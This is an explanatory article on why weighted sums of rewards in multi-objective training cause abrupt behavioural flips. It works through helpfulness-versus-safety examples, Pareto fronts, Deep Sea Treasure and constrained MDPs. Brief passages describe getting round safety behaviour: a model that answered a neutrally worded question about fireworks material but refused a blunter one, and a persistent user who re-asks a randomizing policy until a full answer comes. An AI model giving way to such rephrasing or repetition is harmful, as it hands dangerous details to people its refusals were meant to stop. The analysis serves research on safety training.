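# Abrupt behavioral flips as reward weights vary in multi-objective training

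## What is a weighted sum of rewards, and what counts as a flip?

Multi-objective training means training one system toward several goals at once, such as being helpful and safe, or solving problems correctly and briefly. The usual method scores each goal, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and adds the results into a single number to maximize. Often, a developer who raises the weight on safety slightly gets a slightly more cautious system. Sometimes, though, a developer can move a weight across much of its range without changing the system's behavior at all, and then one more small step takes the behavior from one extreme to the other.

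### Policies, rewards and weights

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the policy assigns a probability to each action in a given situation, the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics or code, it can come from an automatic check.

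An objective is something the designer cares about that has its own reward. Two objectives give each response two numbers, and pairs of numbers have no natural order because one response may be more helpful than another but less safe. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses the term scalarization function for any rule that turns these numbers into one. A weighted sum is a linear scalarization function. The survey's definition requires positive weights that add up to 1, so with two objectives the weights are w and 1 − w. In practice, a developer may use weights that don't add up to 1, as in "helpfulness plus λ times safety". Dividing both weights by their total gives w = 1/(1 + λ) and doesn't change the ranking of responses.

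Weighted sums occur in combined reward models, in length penalties, in regularizers (charges that restrain training) and, less obviously, in data mixtures, such as the blends of web text and biographies that Gu, Lyu and colleagues studied in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), where the share of each source does the work of a weight. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the method the "dominant practical workaround" for the fact that no single policy usually maximizes every reward. Some concrete cases:

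- *O-Researcher* (2026), on a model that writes research reports, puts 0.6 on report quality, 0.2 on tool use and 0.2 on formatting.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) combines a reward model's score with a linear penalty on over-long responses, which applies only where the score is positive.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a formula for reasoning models with five weighted terms: answer, process and format count in favor, safety costs and length against. It also advises treating safety as a hard constraint wherever possible.
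- *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) simply adds up its rewards for reasoning, general quality and language consistency, which amounts to equal weights. Each general prompt there receives either a helpfulness reward or a safety reward, never both, so the balance between the two presumably depends on how many prompts of each kind the training set holds.

Developers have a reason to want behavior to change smoothly as the weight changes. *SURF* (2026) notes that people who train on several objectives often want a family of policies that covers different trade-offs and users' preferences, and sweeping the weight is the obvious way to get one.

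### A borderline request with three possible answers

Suppose a user asks for information that most people would use harmlessly but a few might use to cause harm. The system can answer in full, give a partial answer that leaves out operational details, or refuse.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make this choice between a direct answer, a high-level "safe-completion" and a refusal that offers alternatives. The method was a response to the brittleness of a plain answer-or-refuse rule. The earlier model o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A change in wording caused that jump, while the training weights stayed fixed. GPT-5's reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score instead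 of adding them, so the sums below do not describe GPT-5. The scores in the example are invented, and everything computed from them is illustrative and not a published result.

Suppose the full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the partial answer scores 0.4 on both. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes that no other attainable outcome dominates. Considered as single answers, all three are on the front because the partial answer is safer than the full one and more helpful than the refusal.

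If helpfulness has weight w and the other objective has weight 1 − w, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which is 0.4 for every w. The last two columns of the table replace the partial answer with a better one that scores 0.6 on both objectives.

| w | Full answer | Refusal | Partial (0.4, 0.4) | Best of these | Partial (0.6, 0.6) | Best with the better partial answer |
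|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | refusal | 0.60 | refusal |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | refusal | 0.60 | refusal |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | refusal | 0.60 | partial |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | full and refusal tie | 0.60 | partial |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | full | 0.60 | partial |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | full | 0.60 | full |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | full | 0.60 | full |

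With the weaker partial answer, the refusal wins at every weight below 0.5 and the full answer wins at every weight above it. The partial answer never wins, because the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5. Raising w from 0.05 to 0.45 therefore doesn't change the behavior, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 takes helpfulness from 0 to 1 and safety from 1 to 0. The winning score is 0.51 at both of those weights, since the refusal earns 0.51 at the lower one and the full answer earns 0.51 at the higher, so a developer who tracked only the combined score would miss the change.

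Roijers and colleagues give a case with the same structure. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site, for instance because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but there may be no pair of mineral prices at which that site earns the most. Whether such prices exist depends on where the mixed site lies relative to the line between the other two when the sites are plotted by how much of each mineral they yield.

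The better partial answer scores 0.6 on both objectives. It beats the refusal once w exceeds 0.4 and beats the full answer until w reaches 0.6, so a developer who tries weights near the middle will find it. The formula is the same as before, and the result differs only because this partial answer scores higher.

Most training of language models adds one more term to the score, called the KL penalty. A model can already write and reason before reinforcement learning begins, and developers do not want the pursuit of reward to damage those abilities, so they penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, called the reference policy. The penalty equals a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the trained policy's responses, where P is a response's probability under the trained policy and Q is its probability under the reference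 policy. If the reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time, then a policy that always refuses has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10, and at β = 0.1 its penalty is 0.11. A policy identical to the reference has a penalty of zero.

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use the penalty as of 2026, while many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a coefficient of only 0.001 in its first stage of reinforcement learning. With the penalty, the best policy generally spreads its probability over several answers instead of putting it all on one, so the jump at w = 0.5 can become more gradual.

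### What counts as a flip

A flip is a large change in trained behavior that results from a small change in a weight, with little or no intermediate behavior. The flip threshold is the weight at which two very different behaviors score equally. If the full answer gains a in helpfulness over the refusal and loses b in safety, the two score equally when wa = (1 − w)b, or w = b/(a + b). In the example, a and b are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

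The threshold depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the helpfulness scorer used a scale from 0 to 10 while safety stayed between 0 and 1, the threshold would drop to 1/11, about 0.09. A developer who chose w = 0.5 as an even balance would then be far above the threshold, in the range where the model gives full answers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* lists this sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of weighted sums.

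"Large" and "small" have no agreed cut-offs, so deciding what counts as a flip takes some judgment. With only three answers to choose from, any change in the best one is a step. In the example with the better partial answer, helpfulness jumps from 0 to 0.6 at w = 0.4, but the partial answer then stays best for a fifth of the range of weights, so a developer can aim for it. If it scored 0.51 on both objectives, it would win only between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who tried 0.4 and then 0.6 would see a flip from refusal to full answer, even though some weights in between favor the partial answer. An observed flip therefore always depends on the spacing of the weights tried.

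Two experiments with length penalties show that changing a reward weight sometimes causes a flip and sometimes does not. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) trained reasoning models with penalties on the length of wrong answers, at weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Every nonzero weight ended in collapse, meaning that the reasoning shrank below a set length (500 tokens on one mathematics test) and accuracy fell at least 5% from its peak and stayed down for at least 200 training steps. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), responses grew smoothly longer as the penalty coefficient decreased from 1.0. The two papers use different reward formulas, so their results do not contradict each other.

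### Best policy, trained policy and test average

A claim about flips can be about the best policy in theory, the policy that training actually finds, or the average score on a set of test prompts. These can change quite differently as a weight varies, and the answers to most of the later questions, including whether and how a flip can be avoided, depend on which one the claim is about.

The table above describes the best policy, so it assumes that training always finds the highest-scoring answer, but real training may not. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows this with a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Training rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own sampled answers and added a bonus to keep the answers varied. At the same bonus coefficient, some runs that began with varied answers kept them varied, while runs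 that began with the model stuck on one letter stayed stuck. The objective was identical, so the difference must come from the path that training took.

The weight a developer sets may also differ from its effective weight in training. A common training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. *LEAD* (2026) considers the case where every answer in the group is correct and only the lengths differ. The length weight then multiplies both each reward's difference from the average and the spread, so it cancels, and a weight of 0.01 pushes toward short answers as strongly as a weight of 1.

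Training can even move a system in a direction its reward weights do not favor. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce process models (formal descriptions of workflows), putting extra weight on one aspect of quality at a time. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, every weighted variant drifted toward better pragmatic quality (roughly, how easy the result is to understand) and worse syntactic quality (whether it obeys the notation's rules), whichever aspect carried the extra weight. Results like this make it risky to assume that a trained policy is the best one for its weights.

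Averaging over test requests can hide flips. Suppose three requests have full answers that all score 1 for helpfulness but 0, 0.5 and 0.75 for safety, with refusals scoring 0 and 1 as before. The threshold formula gives flips at w = 0.5, 0.33 and 0.2, so as w rises, average helpfulness climbs in steps from 0 to a third, then two thirds, then 1. With thousands of requests and thresholds spread over the range, the steps would look like a smooth slope, even though each request still jumped from refusal to full answer. Randomness can have the same effect on a single request. A policy that tosses a coin between the full answer and the refusal averages 0.5 on both objectives, better than the weaker partial answer on each, but every user still receives either a full answer or a refusal.

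Bao, Huang and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). Their example is a security expert who asks for code to analyze vulnerabilities and gets either a needless refusal or unsafe compliance, a failure that a high mean score hides. In a pilot with 91 synthetic borderline prompts and four models, they judged that only 13.7% of responses handled the conflict or ambiguity properly. They did not vary any training weights, so the pilot is evidence about what averages conceal but provides little evidence about how often weights cause flips.

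A test can also make a gradual change look like a flip. Yuan and colleagues gave borderline violations intermediate safety scores in training, but labelled every response either safe or unsafe in evaluation. If a yes-or-no label like this had its cut-off at 0.5, a response whose underlying safety fell from 0.55 to 0.45 would drop from 1 to 0 on the test, even though the behavior had barely changed.

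## Why does a weighted sum skip the compromises in between?

The partial answer that scores 0.4 on both objectives never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, although neither the full answer nor the refusal beats it on both objectives. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, the full answer is at (1, 0), the refusal at (0, 1) and the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4). The partial answer loses because it is closer to the origin than the straight line between the other two.

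### Equal scores form a straight line

An outcome with helpfulness h and safety s scores S = wh + (1 − w)s. Solving for s gives

s = S/(1 − w) − [w/(1 − w)] × h

This is a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w), and every outcome on it has the same score. Changing S shifts the line. The slope depends only on w, and is −0.25 at w = 0.2, −1 at w = 0.5 and −4 at w = 0.8.

Maximizing the weighted sum therefore means choosing the line's tilt, then moving the line toward more helpfulness and more safety as far as it can go while still touching an attainable outcome. The last attainable outcome it touches is the optimum. If the front is a smooth curve, the line is usually tangent to it there.

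At w = 0.5, the line reaches the partial answer at S = 0.4, then the full answer and the refusal together at S = 0.5. A slightly steeper line reaches the full answer last, and a slightly flatter one reaches the refusal last. The partial answer is never last at any slope, because at least one of the other two is always still ahead.

The argument doesn't depend on these particular scores. The midpoint between the full answer and the refusal, which the coin toss reaches on average, beats the partial answer on both objectives and so outscores it at every weight. The midpoint's score is the average of the two extremes' scores, so at least one extreme must score as high as the midpoint, and therefore higher than the partial answer. The same argument applies to any other outcome below the line between two extremes, with the point directly above it on the line replacing the midpoint.

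A stretch of the front is non-convex if each outcome on it lies on the worse side of a straight line joining two other attainable outcomes. An outcome on the front is supported if at least one choice of weights makes it the best. The partial answer at (0.4, 0.4) is unsupported, while the better one at (0.6, 0.6) is supported. The better answer wins for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and these limits match the slopes of the lines joining it to the refusal (−2/3) and to the full answer (−3/2).

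In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave an early full statement of the limit, which is that weighted sums reach all parts of the Pareto front only when the front is convex, meaning that it bulges toward the better outcomes throughout. They already called this well known and gave a geometrical argument for it. Reinforcement learning papers often call a front that bends the other way "concave".

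### Gradual change, kinks and jumps

As w changes, the line tilts and its point of contact moves along the front. In *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics*, Seoane and Solé (2013) classified the ways this point can move. They named them after phase transitions in physics, which are changes like water turning to steam, and argued that the Pareto front plays the same mathematical role as a surface physicists use to describe such changes.

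If the front is convex and has no corners, and its slope runs all the way from horizontal to vertical, each weight has its own optimum and behavior changes gradually. Imagine a system that can choose any level of detail, with outcomes along a quarter circle from refusal to full answer. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 would then raise helpfulness from 0.55 to 0.71 to 0.83. (This curve and the next one are invented for illustration.)

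A kink, or second-order transition, occurs when the front is convex but has a corner or ends abruptly. For example, the curve s = 1 − h² ends at the full answer, where its slope is −2. The helpfulness that maximizes the weighted sum is w/(2 − 2w), which rises from 0.5 at w = 0.5 to 0.75 at w = 0.6 and reaches 1 at w = 2/3. Beyond that, no part of the curve is steep enough to match the line, so the full answer stays best at any higher weight. Behavior abruptly stops responding to the weight at w = 2/3, but it doesn't jump there.

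The third case, a jump or first-order transition, requires a non-convex stretch. As the weight changes, the contact point moves along one side of the stretch until, at a single weight, the line touches both sides at once. Past that weight, the optimum is on the far side. Seoane and Solé note that the jump appears in any property that distinguishes the designs, not only in the two scores. Some of the skipped designs are local optima, better than anything close to them, so a search that improves step by step may get stuck there depending on where it starts.

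Many problems offer only a limited number of policies, so every supported point is a corner, and the weights divide into regions with one best policy each. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) maps these regions for Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. The default version has seven regions. In one, the best policy collects nothing because fuel use is weighted too heavily, while in others it favors one ore or the other. Some policies differ mainly in how hard the cart accelerates, so crossing a border between regions doesn't always change behavior much.

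### A network with a kink and a jump

In *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks* (2015), Seoane and Solé tested the classification on a problem with no learning in it, the design of networks that connect a fixed number of nodes with short paths and little wiring. They minimized a weighted sum, with weight λ on path length and 1 − λ on wiring. In one version, they spaced the nodes evenly around a circle, counted path length in hops and measured wiring by the links' physical length. They approximated the Pareto front with a genetic algorithm, so the transition weights are approximate too.

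Above λ ≈ 0.59, the best network is always the complete one, where every pair of nodes has its own link, because the front ends abruptly there. Just below 0.59, the longest links gradually start to disappear. At λ ≈ 0.34, the best network jumps to a star, in which one hub links to every other node. The star keeps paths short with few links, but on a circle it needs some of the long links that the earlier networks have lost, so reaching it takes a drastic rewiring. Networks partway through the rewiring can still be Pareto-optimal, but they lie in a non-convex stretch of the front, so no value of λ selects them. At still lower weights, the network again changes gradually, toward something close to a ring.

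Scattering the nodes at random over a square removed the jump. Link lengths then varied enough for some long links to remain, and the network could change into a star gradually. The star was at a corner of the front and stayed optimal from λ ≈ 0.01 to λ ≈ 0.3.

A straight front is the borderline case. Seoane and Solé derived one exactly for a version in which every link adds the same amount of wiring. In a star network, any two outer nodes are two hops apart. Adding a link between two of them reduces that distance from 2 to 1 and leaves all other distances unchanged. On the scales they used, each new link increases wiring by exactly as much as it reduces path length, so the front is a straight line with slope −1. The star is best when λ is below 1/2, and the complete network is best when λ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every network on the front is optimal, including many that resemble neither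 the star nor the complete network.

*Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (2015) describes the same behavior in a simple model of language. The two costs are the speaker's effort in choosing words and the hearer's effort in decoding them. On one side of the critical weight, the best language has a single word for everything, and on the other side it has a separate word for each object. At the critical weight, all languages without synonyms tie, including one whose word frequencies follow the pattern found in real languages. A designer could reach the intermediate languages only by setting the weight to exactly that value, and even then the score would not favor any of them.

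Whether a jump occurs also depends on how the objectives are measured. When Seoane and Solé kept the same set of possible networks but measured paths on the circle by physical distance instead of hops, the jump disappeared. A two-hop path through a distant hub was no longer short, so the star was no longer on the Pareto front, and the complete network could change smoothly into a ring.

Something similar happens in the running example if we replace each score with its square root. The full answer and the refusal don't move, since 0 and 1 are their own square roots, but the partial answer goes from 0.4 to about 0.63 on both objectives. It is now best for w between roughly 0.37 and 0.63, even though the answers and their ranking on each objective are unchanged. Multiplying a scale by a constant can't do this, because it keeps straight lines straight. But taking square roots amounts to judging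 that going from 0 to 0.4 is worth more than going from 0.4 to 1, and a developer should do it only if that is true.

### Deep Sea Treasure, with the numbers

Deep Sea Treasure, a small game that Vamplew and colleagues introduced, is a standard test problem for this in reinforcement learning. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 11 grid and moves one square at a time, losing one point on the time objective with each step. The game ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the treasure's value is the score on the other objective. In the original version, more valuable treasures are always farther away, so the quickest route to each of the ten is on the Pareto front.

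The first two columns below describe the original game. The other three are calculated from them and are not published results. The weight on treasure is w, and the weight on time is 1 − w.

| Steps | Treasure | Treasure needed to reach the line | Score at w = 0.12 | Score at w = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **−0.76** | −0.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 | −2.40 | −2.30 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 | −4.04 | −3.88 |
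| 7 | 5 | 42.0 | −5.56 | −5.32 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | −6.08 | −5.76 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 | −6.00 | −5.50 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 | −8.56 | −7.82 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 | −6.08 | −4.26 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 | −1.84 | **1.02** |

The nearest treasure gives the outcome (1, −1) and the farthest gives (124, −19). The farthest adds 123 in treasure for 18 more steps, or about 6.8 per step. The third column shows the value a treasure at each distance would need to lie on the straight line between these two outcomes. All eight intermediate treasures fall well short. The one 14 steps away is worth 50 and would need to be worth almost 90. Only the nearest and farthest treasures can therefore be optimal, by the tangent-line argument.

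The threshold formula gives the weight at which the best plan switches from the nearest treasure to the farthest. The farthest treasure gains 123 on one objective and loses 18 on the other, so the two score equally at w = 18/(123 + 18) = 18/141, or about 0.13. The best plan is to take the nearest treasure at w = 0.12 and the farthest at w = 0.14. A developer who tried 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9 would get the farthest treasure all eight times.

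### What learning algorithms found

In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé ran this kind of sweep with 11 weights from 0 to 1. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each move in each square. With a weighted sum, the learner found two of the ten treasures, the nearest and the farthest. They meant one setting, 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, to bring out compromises, but it produced the farthest treasure every time.

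Across the 11 weights, behavior changed exactly once, between treasure weights of 0.3 and 0.4. The calculation above puts the flip at a lower weight because it leaves out discounting. The learner multiplied rewards by 0.9 for every step of delay, a common setting that makes early rewards count for more. This reduces the value of the farthest treasure from 124 to 18.61, and the penalty for 19 steps of travel from 19 to 8.65. The formula then gives 7.65/(17.61 + 7.65), or about 0.303, which falls in the interval where the learner flipped. Discounting more than doubles the threshold. With the same treasure weight of 0.2, a learner that discounts should stop at the nearest treasure, while one that doesn't should go to the farthest.

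Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, repeated the comparison with current software. They used the same discount, trained for 400,000 steps at each of 11 weights, and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sum again found only the two extremes. Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, found those and one more, which varied from run to run. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once instead of a single best policy, found nine of the ten trade-offs.

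It probably didn't miss anything. The tenth point was the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 steps to reach. After discounting it is worth 6.78, less than the 6.89 from the treasure worth 16, which is only nine steps away. The nearer treasure is therefore better on both objectives, so the farther one isn't on the discounted front. The other nine treasures give an area of 801.84, the same as Shah and Jeewa report for the true front. The Chebyshev learner in the 2013 experiment found eight of the ten treasures but reached the one worth 24 in only 0.001% of cases. Van Moffaert and colleagues suspected that their weights were too far apart, but discounting would be enough to explain the result.

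The two experiments agree on the weighted sum, but Chebyshev scalarization found eight treasures in one and three in the other. The weighted sum's result follows from the geometry, so it should recur whenever training works. The number of compromises the Chebyshev learner finds seems to depend much more on the details of training. Shah and Jeewa saw it discover some solutions during learning and then lose them.

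Hypervolume, a common summary measure, barely reflects the missing compromises. It is the area of outcomes that the solutions found match or beat, measured from a poor reference point. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the weighted sum scored 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97%, with just two solutions. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) reports a similar result with neural networks. A baseline that combined the objectives' gradients using fixed weights found only the extremes, while the paper's own method, which gives a single network a target outcome as input, recovered all ten points. The baseline still had 98% of the other method's hypervolume. A measure based on the largest gap between the true front and the solutions found showed the difference clearly, at 0.67 for the baseline and 0.04 for the paper's method.

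Changing the treasures' values while keeping the map and moves the same can test whether the weighted sum missed the middle treasures because it searched poorly. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) used values that make the front convex. Training with different weightings found policies for eight of the ten points, and the paper's own method, MO-MPO, found all ten. Three of the weighted runs ended on the front but not at the best point for their weighting, so some of the remaining gaps may come from training. The comparison is imperfect because the learning algorithms also differed from those in the other experiments, but the result fits the geometric explanation.

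Deep Sea Treasure is also very easy. Cassimon and colleagues count 60 reachable squares with four moves in each, so a complete table has only about 240 entries, and they argue that the problem is often unlike practical ones. This simplicity helps in one way, because if a learner skips eight treasures, the difficulty of finding them is unlikely to be the reason. But the designers chose the treasure values, so the game is not evidence of how often non-convex fronts occur elsewhere. The version also matters for seeing the flip. In MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, *Deep Sea Treasure* uses a convex map by default and provides the original values under the name "concave".

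## Can flips occur when every compromise is reachable in principle?

Papers on alignment often warn that a weighted sum misses any compromise on a non-convex stretch of the Pareto front. Theorems about reinforcement learning show that when policies may choose at random, the front has no such stretches, and every outcome on it is optimal for some choice of weights. These claims are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. But the theorems don't rule out flips, even in problems that meet all their conditions.

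### How randomizing fills the gaps

Suppose a system has two policies, A and B, and before each task it chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Its average score on every objective is p times A's score plus (1 − p) times B's. As p goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the straight line from B's scores to A's. Any point on the line between two attainable averages is therefore attainable too, so the set of attainable averages is convex, and its front can't dip below such a line.

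Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average returns of randomized policies form a convex set. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that this set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof. Each policy determines how often the system takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, so it is linear in the frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Because a linear function maps a polytope to a polytope, the attainable returns also form one, and its corners also come from deterministic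 policies.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that a policy without memory can produce the same averages as tossing a coin at the start. In each state, the policy chooses each action in proportion to how often the coin-tossing system takes it there.

Grand-Clément proves that if the attainable set is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. On a graph, such a set has no dents, so a ruler can rest against any part of its edge.

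The theorem requires that there be finitely many states and actions, that the scores be averages, and that an action have the same consequences whichever objective is being scored. Grand-Clément notes that if the objectives come with different models of the world, the attainable set is still convex, but some outcomes may require policies with memory, and finding the best policy for given weights can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

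The warning about non-convex stretches applies when policies can't randomize. Qiu and colleagues show that some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies maximize no weighted sum. A policy that always gives the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4) is an example. If policies can randomize, a weighted sum still won't find the partial answer, which is no longer on the front because an even coin toss between the full answer and the refusal dominates it. Similarly, mixing the nearest and farthest treasures in Deep Sea Treasure beats the eight between them.

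### Why no weight selects the even mix

If the system gives the full answer with probability p and refuses otherwise, its average helpfulness is p and its average safety is 1 − p. The weighted sum is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)p

The score rises with p when w is above 0.5 and falls with p when w is below 0.5, so the best policy is still one of the extremes. At exactly 0.5, the score doesn't depend on p, so every mixture ties. The scores below use the example's invented numbers.

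| Share of full answers (p) | Average helpfulness | Average safety | Score at w = 0.49 | Score at w = 0.50 | Score at w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **0.510** | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.500 | **0.510** |

The even mix is optimal at w = 0.5, as the theorem guarantees, but so is everything else in the table. At any other weight, one of the extremes scores higher. A developer who wants the even mix therefore can't single it out by choosing a weight, and sweeping the weight still produces a flip from refusal to full answer.

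Qiu and colleagues describe this as a lack of control despite full coverage. In their example, two actions have rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Mixtures of the two are optimal only when the weights are equal, and then all of them tie. They prefer Chebyshev scalarization partly because it can give each such mixture its own weights.

Every flat edge has this problem. With two objectives, an edge has a single slope, so its mixtures are optimal at only one weight, while a corner usually stays optimal over a range of weights. Adding the better partial answer at (0.6, 0.6) gives the example a corner in the middle, but the edges on either side are still flat. Getting averages of (0.3, 0.8), halfway between that answer and the refusal, would require setting w to exactly 0.4, and even then the refusal would score just as well.

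In any problem that meets the theorem's conditions, the weights divide into regions with one best policy each, as in Minecart, and the jumps between regions may be small. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved that deterministic policies at neighboring corners almost always differ in only one state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, found the same structure for long-run average costs. If each borderline request is a separate state, each jump changes the answer to one request, and the average still looks smooth because the thresholds are spread out.

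A jump can still be large if many requests have nearly the same threshold. For example, a crude scorer might give every full answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and every refusal the reverse. All the requests would then flip at w = 0.5. A change in one state can also redirect everything that follows. For a language model that writes word by word, the state is the text so far, and a different opening can determine whether the whole response is a refusal or an answer.

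### A compromise on average or in every response

The coin toss beats the weaker partial answer only on average, and whether the average is the right standard depends on the objective. It usually is when the objective is to limit computation, because a short response to one user offsets a long response to another.

For safety, choosing randomly between a full answer and a refusal is often not equivalent to always giving the same partial answer. If a fair coin decides each time, someone who wants the dangerous details can keep asking, and the chance of at least one full answer after n attempts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, or about 97% after five. Asking again gains nothing if the system always gives the same partial answer. The coin toss has the higher average safety score, but it offers hardly any protection against a persistent user.

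The result also depends on whether the developer combines the two scores before or after averaging. Suppose a response is worth the lower of its two scores. The full answer and the refusal are then worth 0 each, so the coin toss between them is worth 0 on average, while the partial answer is worth 0.4. But if the developer averages each objective first and then takes the lower average, the coin toss gets 0.5 and beats the partial answer. The convexity theorem applies to the averages, so it doesn't guarantee anything about individual responses.

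Randomizing also has practical drawbacks. Szepesvári points out that using a die to decide what each customer sees raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Grand-Clément raises a similar worry about health care, where a doctor would have to explain why a treatment was chosen at random. But if randomization is banned, even checking whether any deterministic policy can meet a set of requirements is NP-hard, as Szepesvári shows.

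### A task that no fixed weights can specify

Developers often want to maximize one objective while requiring a minimum on another. Optimizing a weighted sum of the two may not be equivalent to this, whatever weight they choose.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. A robot moves among a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two allowed moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which in the long run puts the robot in each place a third of the time.

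We now replace the requirements with rewards of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at site 1 and λ₂ for each step at site 2.

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the best policy returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there. That leaves only half for the two sites, which need two thirds between them.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at site 1 forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays at site 2 forever.
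- If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward wherever the robot is, so every policy is optimal.

The remaining ties don't make the desired policy optimal either. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal and above 1, for instance, time at the base only lowers the score. The desired policy is therefore optimal only when λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 1, and there it ties with every other policy, including staying at site 1 forever. This agrees with the coverage theorem, but as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say, it doesn't show how to find the right policy.

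Szepesvári explains why the problem is general. Any problem with a single fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but a problem with requirements may have only randomized solutions. In that case, even merging the rewards with the ideal weights leaves a deterministic optimal policy that can't solve the original problem. The randomized solution is also optimal for the merged reward, but it scores no higher than the other optimal policies.

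One of his examples shows how much randomizing can gain. A system starts on the left or on the right. On the right it earns 1 on both rewards. On the left it can stay, earning 0 on both, or move, earning 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The second reward must average at least 0, and only the first step counts. As an illustration, suppose the system starts on the left three quarters of the time. Always moving averages 1 on the first reward but −0.5 on the second, which breaks the requirement. Always staying averages 0.25 on both. Moving a third of the time averages exactly 0 on the second reward and 0.5 on the first, twice as much as staying. This mixture maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards only when the two weights are equal, and then moving and staying tie.

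Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, so a player could choose rock every time. But the opponent could then switch to paper. Playing at random is the right strategy because it remains safe if the opponent adapts, which a calculation that holds the opponent fixed can't show. In a problem with requirements, the weights take the opponent's place.

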